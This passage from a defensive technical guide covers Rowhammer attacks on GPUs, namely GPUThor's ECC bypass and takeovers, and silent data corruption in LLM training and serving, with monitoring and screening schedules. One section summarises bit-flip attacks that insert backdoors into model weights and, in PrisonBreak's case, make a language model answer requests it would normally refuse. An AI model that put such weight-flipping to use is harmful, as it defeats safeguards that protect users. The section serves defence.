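| 387 double flips in 16-byte blocks, 306 of them on the A5000 | All four | Off |
| 2 triple flips in 16-byte blocks | A5000 | Off |
| Takeover through page tables | All four | Off |
| 94 detected but uncorrectable errors and 1 silent error, in four banks | A6000 | On |
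| Takeover through page tables | A6000 | On |

The GPUThor researchers rented the A4000, A4500 and A5000 from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly attributes the 387 double flips and two triple flips to cards with ECC on, and wrongly reports a takeover of all four cards in that state. The researchers worked inside their own virtual machines on the rented cards, so the takeovers there presumably gave them control of a virtual machine rather than the provider's host.

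The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes the ECC settings correctly. It reports 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent error, which came from hammering a single bank of the A6000 for a day. The figure of 94 comes from a newer version of the paper and covers four banks.

### HBM, GDDR7 and the A100

*GPUThor* found no flips on newer GDDR6 cards such as the L4 and L40, on the RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X, or on the A30, a data-centre card with HBM2. The researchers tested only one gigabyte of memory on each card, using patterns developed for the A4000 to A6000.

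Even the chip generation doesn't reliably predict whether a card is vulnerable. The A10 has GDDR6 memory and the same processor design as the A6000, but it showed no flips, possibly because its memory uses a different form of TRR. The researchers identified the memory maker only for their own A6000, which has Samsung chips, so buyers can't yet tell from the maker's name which cards are safe.

HBM is vulnerable in principle. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 activations. But the testers controlled the memory directly, and nobody in the work described here has flipped a bit in HBM from a program on a GPU.

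*GPUThor* argues that a triple flip would get past the A100's SECDED code and allow a takeover. This follows from how the code works, but the researchers didn't test an A100 or produce flips on any card with HBM. If flips did occur, the A100's error containment would at least keep one user's double flip from stopping everyone else's programs.

There is also no evidence either way for GDDR7. The paper lists no GDDR7 card among those tested, although The Next Web reports that the researchers found no flips on it. GDDR7 has on-die ECC, which would correct some flips, but attackers have produced flips on DDR5, which also has it.

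Nvidia updated its advice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers for research, Nvidia recommends turning on both ECC and the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and resets, and reviewing who shares a GPU. For greater assurance, it recommends its data-centre products. OSG adds that a driver update alone doesn't fully fix the problem.

The Next Web gave 15 November 2026 as the date for publishing the attack code. The firm should assume that attackers now have it.

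### What an attacker can do to a model

With eight flips, an attacker needed some luck to find one at a useful position in a weight. On the A6000, GPUThor found 114,488 flips per gigabyte with ECC off, or about one for every 75,000 bits. If they are spread evenly, about 7,000 would hit the top exponent bit of a float16 weight. More than half of the flips occurred where the memory held only ones, so they turned a 1 into a 0. Those flips can't affect the top exponent bit in nearly all weights, because it is already 0. That leaves up to about 3,500 flips per gigabyte that could make a weight enormous.

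ECC remains the most useful setting on the card for protecting a model's weights, because mainly triple flips can then alter a weight silently. The one triple flip found in four banks corresponds to about two per gigabyte, compared with more than 100,000 flips per gigabyte without ECC. The figure of two is a rough estimate from a single event, but headlines about "broken" ECC obscure how large the difference is.

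An attacker who can choose flips precisely can change a model's behavior without ruining the model. The ROBBIN attack (2026) uses chosen flips to insert a backdoor. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that one flip can be enough. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025) uses at most 25 flips to make a language model answer requests it would normally refuse.

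These attacks are harder to notice than random damage because the model still responds normally to most prompts. The model file on disk is also unchanged, so its signature remains valid.

The file is no longer safe if the flip occurs while a team is fine-tuning the model, because the training program would save the altered weights as part of the new model and the firm would then sign them. Before signing, the firm should compare any weights that training was supposed to leave unchanged with the original file. This check works well for adapters, which don't change the base model's weights, but not for full fine-tuning, which changes nearly every weight.

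### Why control-flow integrity misses a reversed branch

FrameFlip (2024) flips one bit in the code of a shared library rather than in the model's weights. The flip reverses a branch, a point where the program chooses between two paths. On x86 processors, the instructions "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by a single bit. The flip affects every program that uses that copy of the library, whichever model it runs.

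GPUBreach does something similar on the GPU. It gains access to all of the GPU's memory, then changes one branch in Nvidia's cuBLAS library. Security Affairs quotes the researchers as saying that this can reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to 0% and is stealthier than changing the weights.

One reason control-flow integrity (CFI) misses such attacks is that the wrong branch is still legal, since both destinations are in the program's control-flow graph. A stricter graph would do little to help.

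The flip could instead change the distance of a direct jump, so that the program lands in the middle of an unrelated function. This destination is illegal, but CFI doesn't check direct jumps because it relies on the code being unchangeable. A shadow stack might happen to stop the program later, if the program reaches a return whose address doesn't match.

To detect the change, the firm has to compare the code in memory with the original. On Linux, programs normally share one copy of a library's code in the system's file cache. `sha256sum` usually reads the same copy, so it can reveal a flip even when the file on disk is intact. If the hash is wrong, the firm should save the altered copy before restarting, because a restart replaces it with a clean one. Code in GPU memory has no equally simple check, so the firm has to watch for changes in the model's answers.

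### What to do about the shared workstation

The firm should turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, and confirm after each restart that they are active. Even with both on, it should not let people who don't trust each other share a GPU.

Rowhammer is another reason to give each team its own card and its own virtual machine (VM), as recommended earlier. With separate cards, one team's program can't hammer the other team's weights. If an attacker takes over the GPU driver inside a VM, they should gain root access only to that VM, and the IOMMU should stop the card from accessing the rest of the host's memory. The attacker would need another flaw to escape the VM.

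A team can still be attacked by code it runs itself, so new packages with GPU code should run first on a card and VM that hold no valuable models or keys. A separate VM isn't enough if its card still holds another project's weights.

**Alarms on error counts** are useful because ECC slows the attack down and the search for suitable flips causes many corrected errors. With ECC on, the researchers needed about four days to find those flips without causing a crash, then less than two minutes for the attack itself. A faster method took up to 18 hours but crashed the card repeatedly. The limit suggested in the previous section, more than ten corrected errors on one card in a day, should give the firm time to react to either method.

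The alarm has to go off early because the researchers found that the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. A count that levels off at a high value doesn't mean the problem has ended. The counter also records a miscorrected triple flip as an ordinary correction, so the firm can't use it to tell whether an attack succeeded.

When the alarm goes off on the workstation, the firm should first stop the programs on the card, save copies of them and note who started them. If it just moved all the work to another card, the attacking program might move with it. Then it can run Nvidia's memory diagnostics. Errors that continue during the diagnostics suggest a faulty cell. If the errors stop and return only when one particular program runs, the firm should investigate that program. This pattern doesn't prove an attack, since a weak cell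 may fail only under a heavy load, but the firm shouldn't run the program on a shared card again until it knows the cause.

**Weight checksums** can reveal damage that ECC misses. After loading a model, the serving program hashes the weights in GPU memory and stores the hash on the host. It recalculates the hash every few minutes and reloads the model if the hash changes. Many engines rearrange or quantise weights while loading them, so the hash usually won't match the file's. To avoid accepting weights that were damaged before the first hash, the firm can load the model twice, on different cards if possible, and compare the hashes.

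With a check every ten minutes, up to ten minutes of answers may be wrong, so the firm should record when each check passed. It should also use a proper hash, because two flips can cancel each other out in a simple sum.

The firm also needs a short set of test prompts with known answers. Checksums and test prompts detect different attacks:

| Attack | Weight checksum | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
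| A flip that ruins a weight | Detects it | Usually detect it |
| A backdoor in the weights | Detects it | Probably miss it |
| A reversed branch in a library | Misses it | Detect it if answers change noticeably |
| A wrong activation during one request | Misses it | Usually miss it |
| Takeover of the host | Unreliable, because the attacker can falsify the result | Unreliable for the same reason |

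Only new hardware can remove the underlying weakness. A stronger error-correcting code could correct several flips in one block, but it would need more check bits and perhaps more time for each access.

Other fixes would prevent the flips. With *refresh management*, the memory controller counts activations and gives the chip extra time to refresh vulnerable rows when the count gets too high. The GDDR6 standard includes this command, but a card benefits only if its controller and memory use it. *Per-row activation counting* gives every row its own counter, so an attacker can't use decoys to push a hammered row out of a small tracker. *GPUThor* recommends both approaches but says their overhead on GPUs is largely unknown. Intel's *Rowhammer* warns against treating any one mitigation as complete, after more than a decade of attacks on such defences.

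The firm can't add these features to its existing cards. If it has to let strangers run GPU code, it should move that work off its A6000s, preferably to a data-centre card with HBM, and give each user a whole card. For its own two teams, separate cards and VMs with ECC and the IOMMU turned on are reasonable until it buys replacements. When it does, it should ask the supplier whether the new card uses refresh management and can correct more than one flipped bit in a block. A lack of published bit flips on a card is encouraging but shouldn't decide the purchase, because the A6000 also had none before 2025.

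## Finding processors that compute wrong results silently

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory can't help if a number is already wrong when it arrives. Suppose a GPU multiplies 3 by 5, and a defective circuit returns 7 instead of 15, a difference of one bit. The memory controller calculates check bits for 7 and stores them with it, so every later read passes the check. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) lists errors during computation among the main gaps in ECC. A wrong value that the hardware produces without reporting an error is usually called *silent data corruption* (SDC).

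Two papers described the problem in data-centre CPUs in 2021: *Cores that don't count*, by Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google, and *Silent data corruptions at scale*, by Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues at Meta. It has since become a GPU problem too, because training a large model keeps thousands of GPUs working on one result for weeks.

### Twenty-three defective GPUs

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of defective GPUs. It examines 23 from ByteDance's training clusters. Ten had failed a numerical check in an offline stress test that used real training work. The other 13 had disrupted a training job, for example by causing a crash or an invalid number.

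Tests before deployment found only 25% of the faults. Another 25% appeared in the first two months, 10% within six months and 40% around a year after deployment. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the circuits wear out, and the manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes their electrical resistance. Errors also usually became more frequent once a GPU had started to fail, which suggests wear. The dates alone don't prove it, since a GPU may have a fault for months before any job triggers it. Either way, testing a GPU once before deployment isn't enough.

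The faults were in many different places. Plain matrix multiplication, which most stress tests use, produced the first wrong value on only four of the 23 GPUs. On others it came from attention, normalisation or the code that distributes text among parts of a model. Zheng and colleagues tested the four GPUs further:

| Number format | GPUs with errors, out of four |
|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 3 |
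| 32-bit floating point | 3 |
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) | 2 |
| 8-bit integer | 2 |
| bfloat16 and float16 | 0 |

A stress test that used only bfloat16 would have passed all four. However, a separate ByteDance study, discussed below, found a GPU that failed in that format. The errors could also depend on the size of the numbers, and one GPU failed only within certain ranges.

ECC counts, temperatures and clock speeds all looked normal on the defective GPUs. Some of these GPUs made an error every time the researchers replayed the work that had exposed the defect. The rarest error appeared about once in 100 million replays.

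Standard tests missed most of ByteDance's confirmed defective GPUs. GPU-Burn, which multiplies matrices in a loop, found 20% of them, and the hardware diagnostics found 30%. The best offline test, PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose faults, found only 37.5%.

### A misleading crash and an unstable spike

Engineers can spend weeks looking for a software bug when the hardware is at fault. One incident involved a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. The program counts how many pieces each sub-network will receive, then builds a table that assigns them. A GPU made an error during this step, and the program crashed several lines later with a message about mismatched sizes, although the code at that point was correct.

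In the other incident, the *loss*, which measures how wrong a model's predictions are, jumped. Engineers ran the job ten times from the same *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the training state. The loss jumped in six runs and stayed normal in four, and the later jumps came at quite different steps from the earlier ones. A software bug would usually recur at the same step, so the engineers stopped the job and took the affected machines offline.

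### Tracing the fault to one GPU

ByteDance's diagnosis system, SDCHunter, compares GPUs that do identical work. This requires *deterministic* training, in which the same inputs always give the same bits. Ordinary training isn't deterministic because GPUs vary the order of operations, which changes how the results are rounded. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the program does the subtraction first.

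SDCHunter works as follows:

1. During all training, the software fixes the random seeds, the order of additions and the pattern of communication between GPUs.
2. When something suspicious happens, SDCHunter reloads a recent checkpoint. It divides the cluster into two replicas and gives both the same data.
3. A large model runs in *pipeline stages*, groups of layers on different machines. SDCHunter hashes the values that pass between stages and compares the hashes from the two replicas. If it can't tell which replica is wrong, it adds a third on spare machines.
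4. It removes the suspect group of machines, and training resumes from the last verified checkpoint.
5. Away from the main job, it replays the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, this time hashing every intermediate tensor. The first tensor that differs identifies the GPU and the operation that failed.
6. It replays the same work on that GPU many times to confirm the fault before repair.

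On models with 50 and 150 billion parameters, SDCHunter slowed training by less than 4%, typically about 3%. Training resumed within an hour, and finding the faulty GPU took less than another hour. The system has handled 40 incidents.

Hashing only at stage boundaries keeps the overhead low. Hashing after every operation made the program almost eight times slower. Heavy monitoring also made two of the defective GPUs fail less often, probably because it changed the timing of their work.

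Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter found every confirmed defective GPU. This is weak evidence of its coverage, because a defective GPU that it missed might never have been confirmed as defective. In a test with artificial faults, it found 91% of them. Deterministic training slowed ByteDance's training by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%, but the company wrote some of its own GPU code to achieve this. A smaller firm that relies on PyTorch's deterministic settings may lose more speed.

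### Why rare errors cost the most to trace

If a GPU visibly disturbs the loss in 0.1% of training steps, engineers who replay 1,000 steps will see one error on average, but they have about a 37% chance of seeing none. They would need to replay about 3,000 steps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

At this error rate, Zheng and colleagues estimate that repeating the spoiled training takes 1.5% of the full run's computing time, while finding the faulty GPU with an older replay method takes 29%. An error ten times as rare takes ten times as long to reproduce, so tracing it this way would take as much computing time as 2.9 full training runs.

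Removing more machines than necessary can be more efficient than finding exactly which ones are faulty. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), ByteDance removed whole pipeline groups (of eight machines, for example), although usually only one or two machines were faulty.

### Checks that run during training

SDCHunter starts only after someone notices a problem, and often nobody does. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a system that checks results while ByteDance's models train. In 35 million GPU-hours, Aegis found 18 incidents on 13 defective GPUs. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure.

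One of its checks is a checksum for matrix multiplication. Take this product:

| A | B | A × B | Row sums of A × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 | 41 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 | 93 |

The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these two sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, the same as the row sums of the product. If the GPU returned 54 instead of 50, the second row would add up to 97 and the check would fail. For large matrices, the extra work is small compared with the full multiplication.

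In bfloat16, however, rounding differences can be larger than the error being checked for. GPUs usually add up the products in 32-bit precision and round only the final result, so Aegis takes its checksum before that rounding. This version caught nearly all artificial errors that were about as large as normal 32-bit rounding differences. The bfloat16 version caught none of them, and matched that detection rate only when the errors were roughly 10,000 times larger.

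In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues trained models on faulty machines that a cloud provider had removed from service. Their checksums mostly failed to detect the errors. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that this was because the faults were outside matrix multiplication, while Lei and colleagues point to rounding.

Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later. Aegis also compares checksums of the original and recomputed results, and any difference reveals an error. This check found 12 of the 18 incidents, partly because it covers operations other than matrix multiplication. It also caught a bit flip in GPU memory that ECC should have corrected but didn't report.

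Altenbernd and colleagues propose a simpler method, which detects a sudden change in how far a training step moves the model's weights and then recomputes that step. In models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, recomputation restored the normal loss despite artificial faults. Without it, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. The method misses errors that barely affect the weights. The researchers also made recovery easier by turning the faults off during recomputation.

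*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu et al., 2026) combines three measures. It computes the queries and keys twice, because errors in these inputs to attention barely affect the loss at first but do lasting damage. It compares the size of other intermediate results across GPUs. Finally, it multiplies gradients, the numbers that determine how the weights change, by 2^15 and divides them by the same factor before the update. This turns many zeros in the exponent into ones, so a bit flip is more likely to shrink a gradient than to enlarge it.

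With 10 wrong values per fault, the size comparison caught only 35% of faults in a Llama model and 15% in a Qwen model. With 100,000 wrong values, it caught 85% and 67%. Training still ended close to normal, so the undetected faults apparently did little harm.

The most thorough approach is to compute everything twice, which would normally double the work. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces this overhead by using the recomputation that training does anyway and by running other checks while GPUs wait for data.

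| Method | Models tested | What it checks | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDCHunter | 50 and 150 billion parameters | The whole job, but only after a visible problem | Under 4% |
| Aegis | 70 and 268 billion, and production jobs | Matrix multiplication, attention and recomputed results | 0.86% in production, where it sampled some checks; up to 2.6% otherwise |
| Step recomputation | 60 million to 1.3 billion | Unusually large changes to the weights | About 1%, or 11–12% in tests by Xia and colleagues |
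| TrainSDC | 0.6 and 1 billion | Queries and keys directly, other results by their size | 1.65–6.76% |
| SpareTrain | Llama-3-70B, Mistral-Large, Llama-4-Scout | Every operation | 3–14% |

Aegis has the best evidence for large training runs because it found real faults in production. Other ByteDance tests found only one defective GPU that it had missed. The evidence for step recomputation and TrainSDC comes from small models and artificial faults. It is unclear why the two measurements of step recomputation's overhead differ so much.

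Lei and colleagues found that all their incidents came from lasting defects, but these caused errors only some of the time, so repeating a calculation on the same GPU often reveals them. If a GPU always makes the same error, the repeated results will match, and only a comparison with another GPU or a known answer would expose the fault.

### Do artificial faults resemble real ones?

Many experiments imitate hardware faults by flipping one bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* tests this assumption by simulating the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU. The researchers fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, ran 63 small programs and compared the results with those of a healthy chip. The simulations produced about 600 million wrong values:

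| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.7% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.3% |
| Infinity or NaN ("not a number") | 1.0% |

Fewer than 40% of the wrong ordinary numbers were due to a single flipped bit, and flips were least common in the exponent. Wrong values tended to appear at regular intervals in the output. A fault in the circuits that schedule work could corrupt 20–75% of the output from one of the GPU's processing units.

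Single-bit flips are therefore a poor model of a defective GPU. They are useful for finding which bits are dangerous, but they can't show how often a real fault will do harm. The NaN alarms that many training programs rely on would catch few individual errors.

The simulation has limits too. Its output memory started filled with zeros, so a calculation that never ran left a zero, but in a real program it might leave old data. The simulated faults were also permanent, whereas many of ByteDance's GPUs failed only occasionally.

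*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic fault patterns from a simulated Nvidia H100 in 7,664 training runs. Models generally withstood infrequent faults, but in some circuits and number formats, even moderate fault rates made training fail.

### Errors while serving a model

During training, the GPUs combine their gradients at every step, so an arithmetic error on one GPU can alter every copy of the weights and end up in the next checkpoint. When a model only answers requests, an error normally affects one reply, or several if the engine stores a wrong intermediate result and reuses it for prompts that begin the same way. But if the firm splits its model across all eight GPUs, every request passes through the defective GPU.

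A badly damaged GPU may be easy to notice. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a small Qwen model with vLLM on faulty RTX graphics cards, and all 220 requests in one test triggered vLLM's warning about NaN values. This is compatible with the 1% in the simulation, because each request involves billions of calculations and one NaN can spread to everything computed from it.

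Smaller errors are harder to see. The researchers also gave models running on healthy GPUs document-search scores computed on faulty ones. In 7 of 27 cases chosen because the search results had changed, a model consistently read or cited different evidence but gave the same verdict, so checking only the verdicts would have missed the change. In a larger test without that selection, faulty scores changed the citations in 5 of 382 comparisons, while repeating the healthy run changed them in 8.

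Comparing the text of two replies is therefore a poor hardware test. The firm should give two groups of GPUs the same input, with the same software, settings and batch of requests, and compare the numbers the model computes before it outputs each word. If the GPUs are healthy and of the same type, and the code is deterministic, these numbers should be identical.

A *known-answer test* compares a GPU's output with a known correct answer, so it doesn't need a second GPU. Yi and colleagues multiply matrices of whole numbers chosen so that 32-bit arithmetic can represent every intermediate sum exactly. Any difference from the correct answer must then be an error. One GPU returned 405,613.25 where the correct answer was 405,760.

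The firm can build such a test with whole numbers between −8 and 8 and rows of 4,096 entries. No sum can then exceed 262,144, so 32-bit floating point, which is exact for whole numbers up to about 16.8 million, represents every sum exactly. The test must read the 32-bit result, because rounding it to bfloat16 would hide small errors. It should also include matrices as large as the model's, since some of the faulty cards failed more often on matrices of that size than in short tests.

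### A screening schedule for the example firm

ByteDance found 13 defective GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 2.7 million. Meta had six incidents during the Llama 3 run, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. At those rates, the firm's eight-GPU server would have a silent fault about once every 40 to 50 years, compared with an uncorrectable memory error about every 15 months. The true rate is probably higher, because both counts include only errors that somebody found. Even so, quick, regular tests make more sense for this firm than checking every calculation.

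The main test should be a *layer replay*, in which each card runs one layer of the firm's own model on the same recorded inputs and a script compares hashes of the outputs. The test uses the model's real operations and number ranges. With eight identical cards, a card whose hash differs from the others is suspect.

| When | Test | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before a new or repaired card enters service | Manufacturer's diagnostics, whole-number matrices in every format the firm uses, and a night of layer replays | About a day |
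| During every request | vLLM's NaN warning | None set aside |
| Every night | 100 layer replays on each card | About ten minutes |
| Every three months | Whole-number matrices and a night of layer replays | One night |
| After a driver or engine update | Layer replays, with new reference hashes | About ten minutes |
| After fine-tuning a model for customers | The same training again on another card, then a comparison of the two model files | As long as the original training |
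| After an unexplained crash or jump in the loss | The same steps from the last checkpoint, on the original card and another one | Several hours |

If a defective card gets 1% of replays wrong, the nightly test has a 63% chance of catching it on the first night and a 99.9% chance within a week. If the card fails only once in 10,000 replays, replaying all night, about 4,800 times, has a 38% chance of catching it. No practical testing schedule would reliably find the rarest fault in ByteDance's collection.

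Running fine-tuning twice doubles the compute, but it can catch errors too rare for the other tests and helps detect the deliberate bit flips described in the previous section. It works only with deterministic training and two cards of the same type. For a long training run, the firm could repeat a sample of the steps, though this would miss most isolated errors.

CPUs can fail in the same way, so the nightly job should also have every CPU core decompress a fixed file and check the hash of the output.

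If a card fails, the firm should take it out of service and keep the inputs that exposed the fault. The card should stay out of service even if it passes tests after a restart. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU that passed every offline test immediately after a reboot but produced silent errors again a month later. The manufacturer's test may also find nothing, since it detected only two of eight faulty machines in their study. In that case, the saved inputs are the best evidence for a warranty claim.

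As with failing memory, the firm should reload the model from its signed files on healthy cards. It should treat any model trained on the faulty card since the card last passed a test as suspect, and retrain it before signing it.
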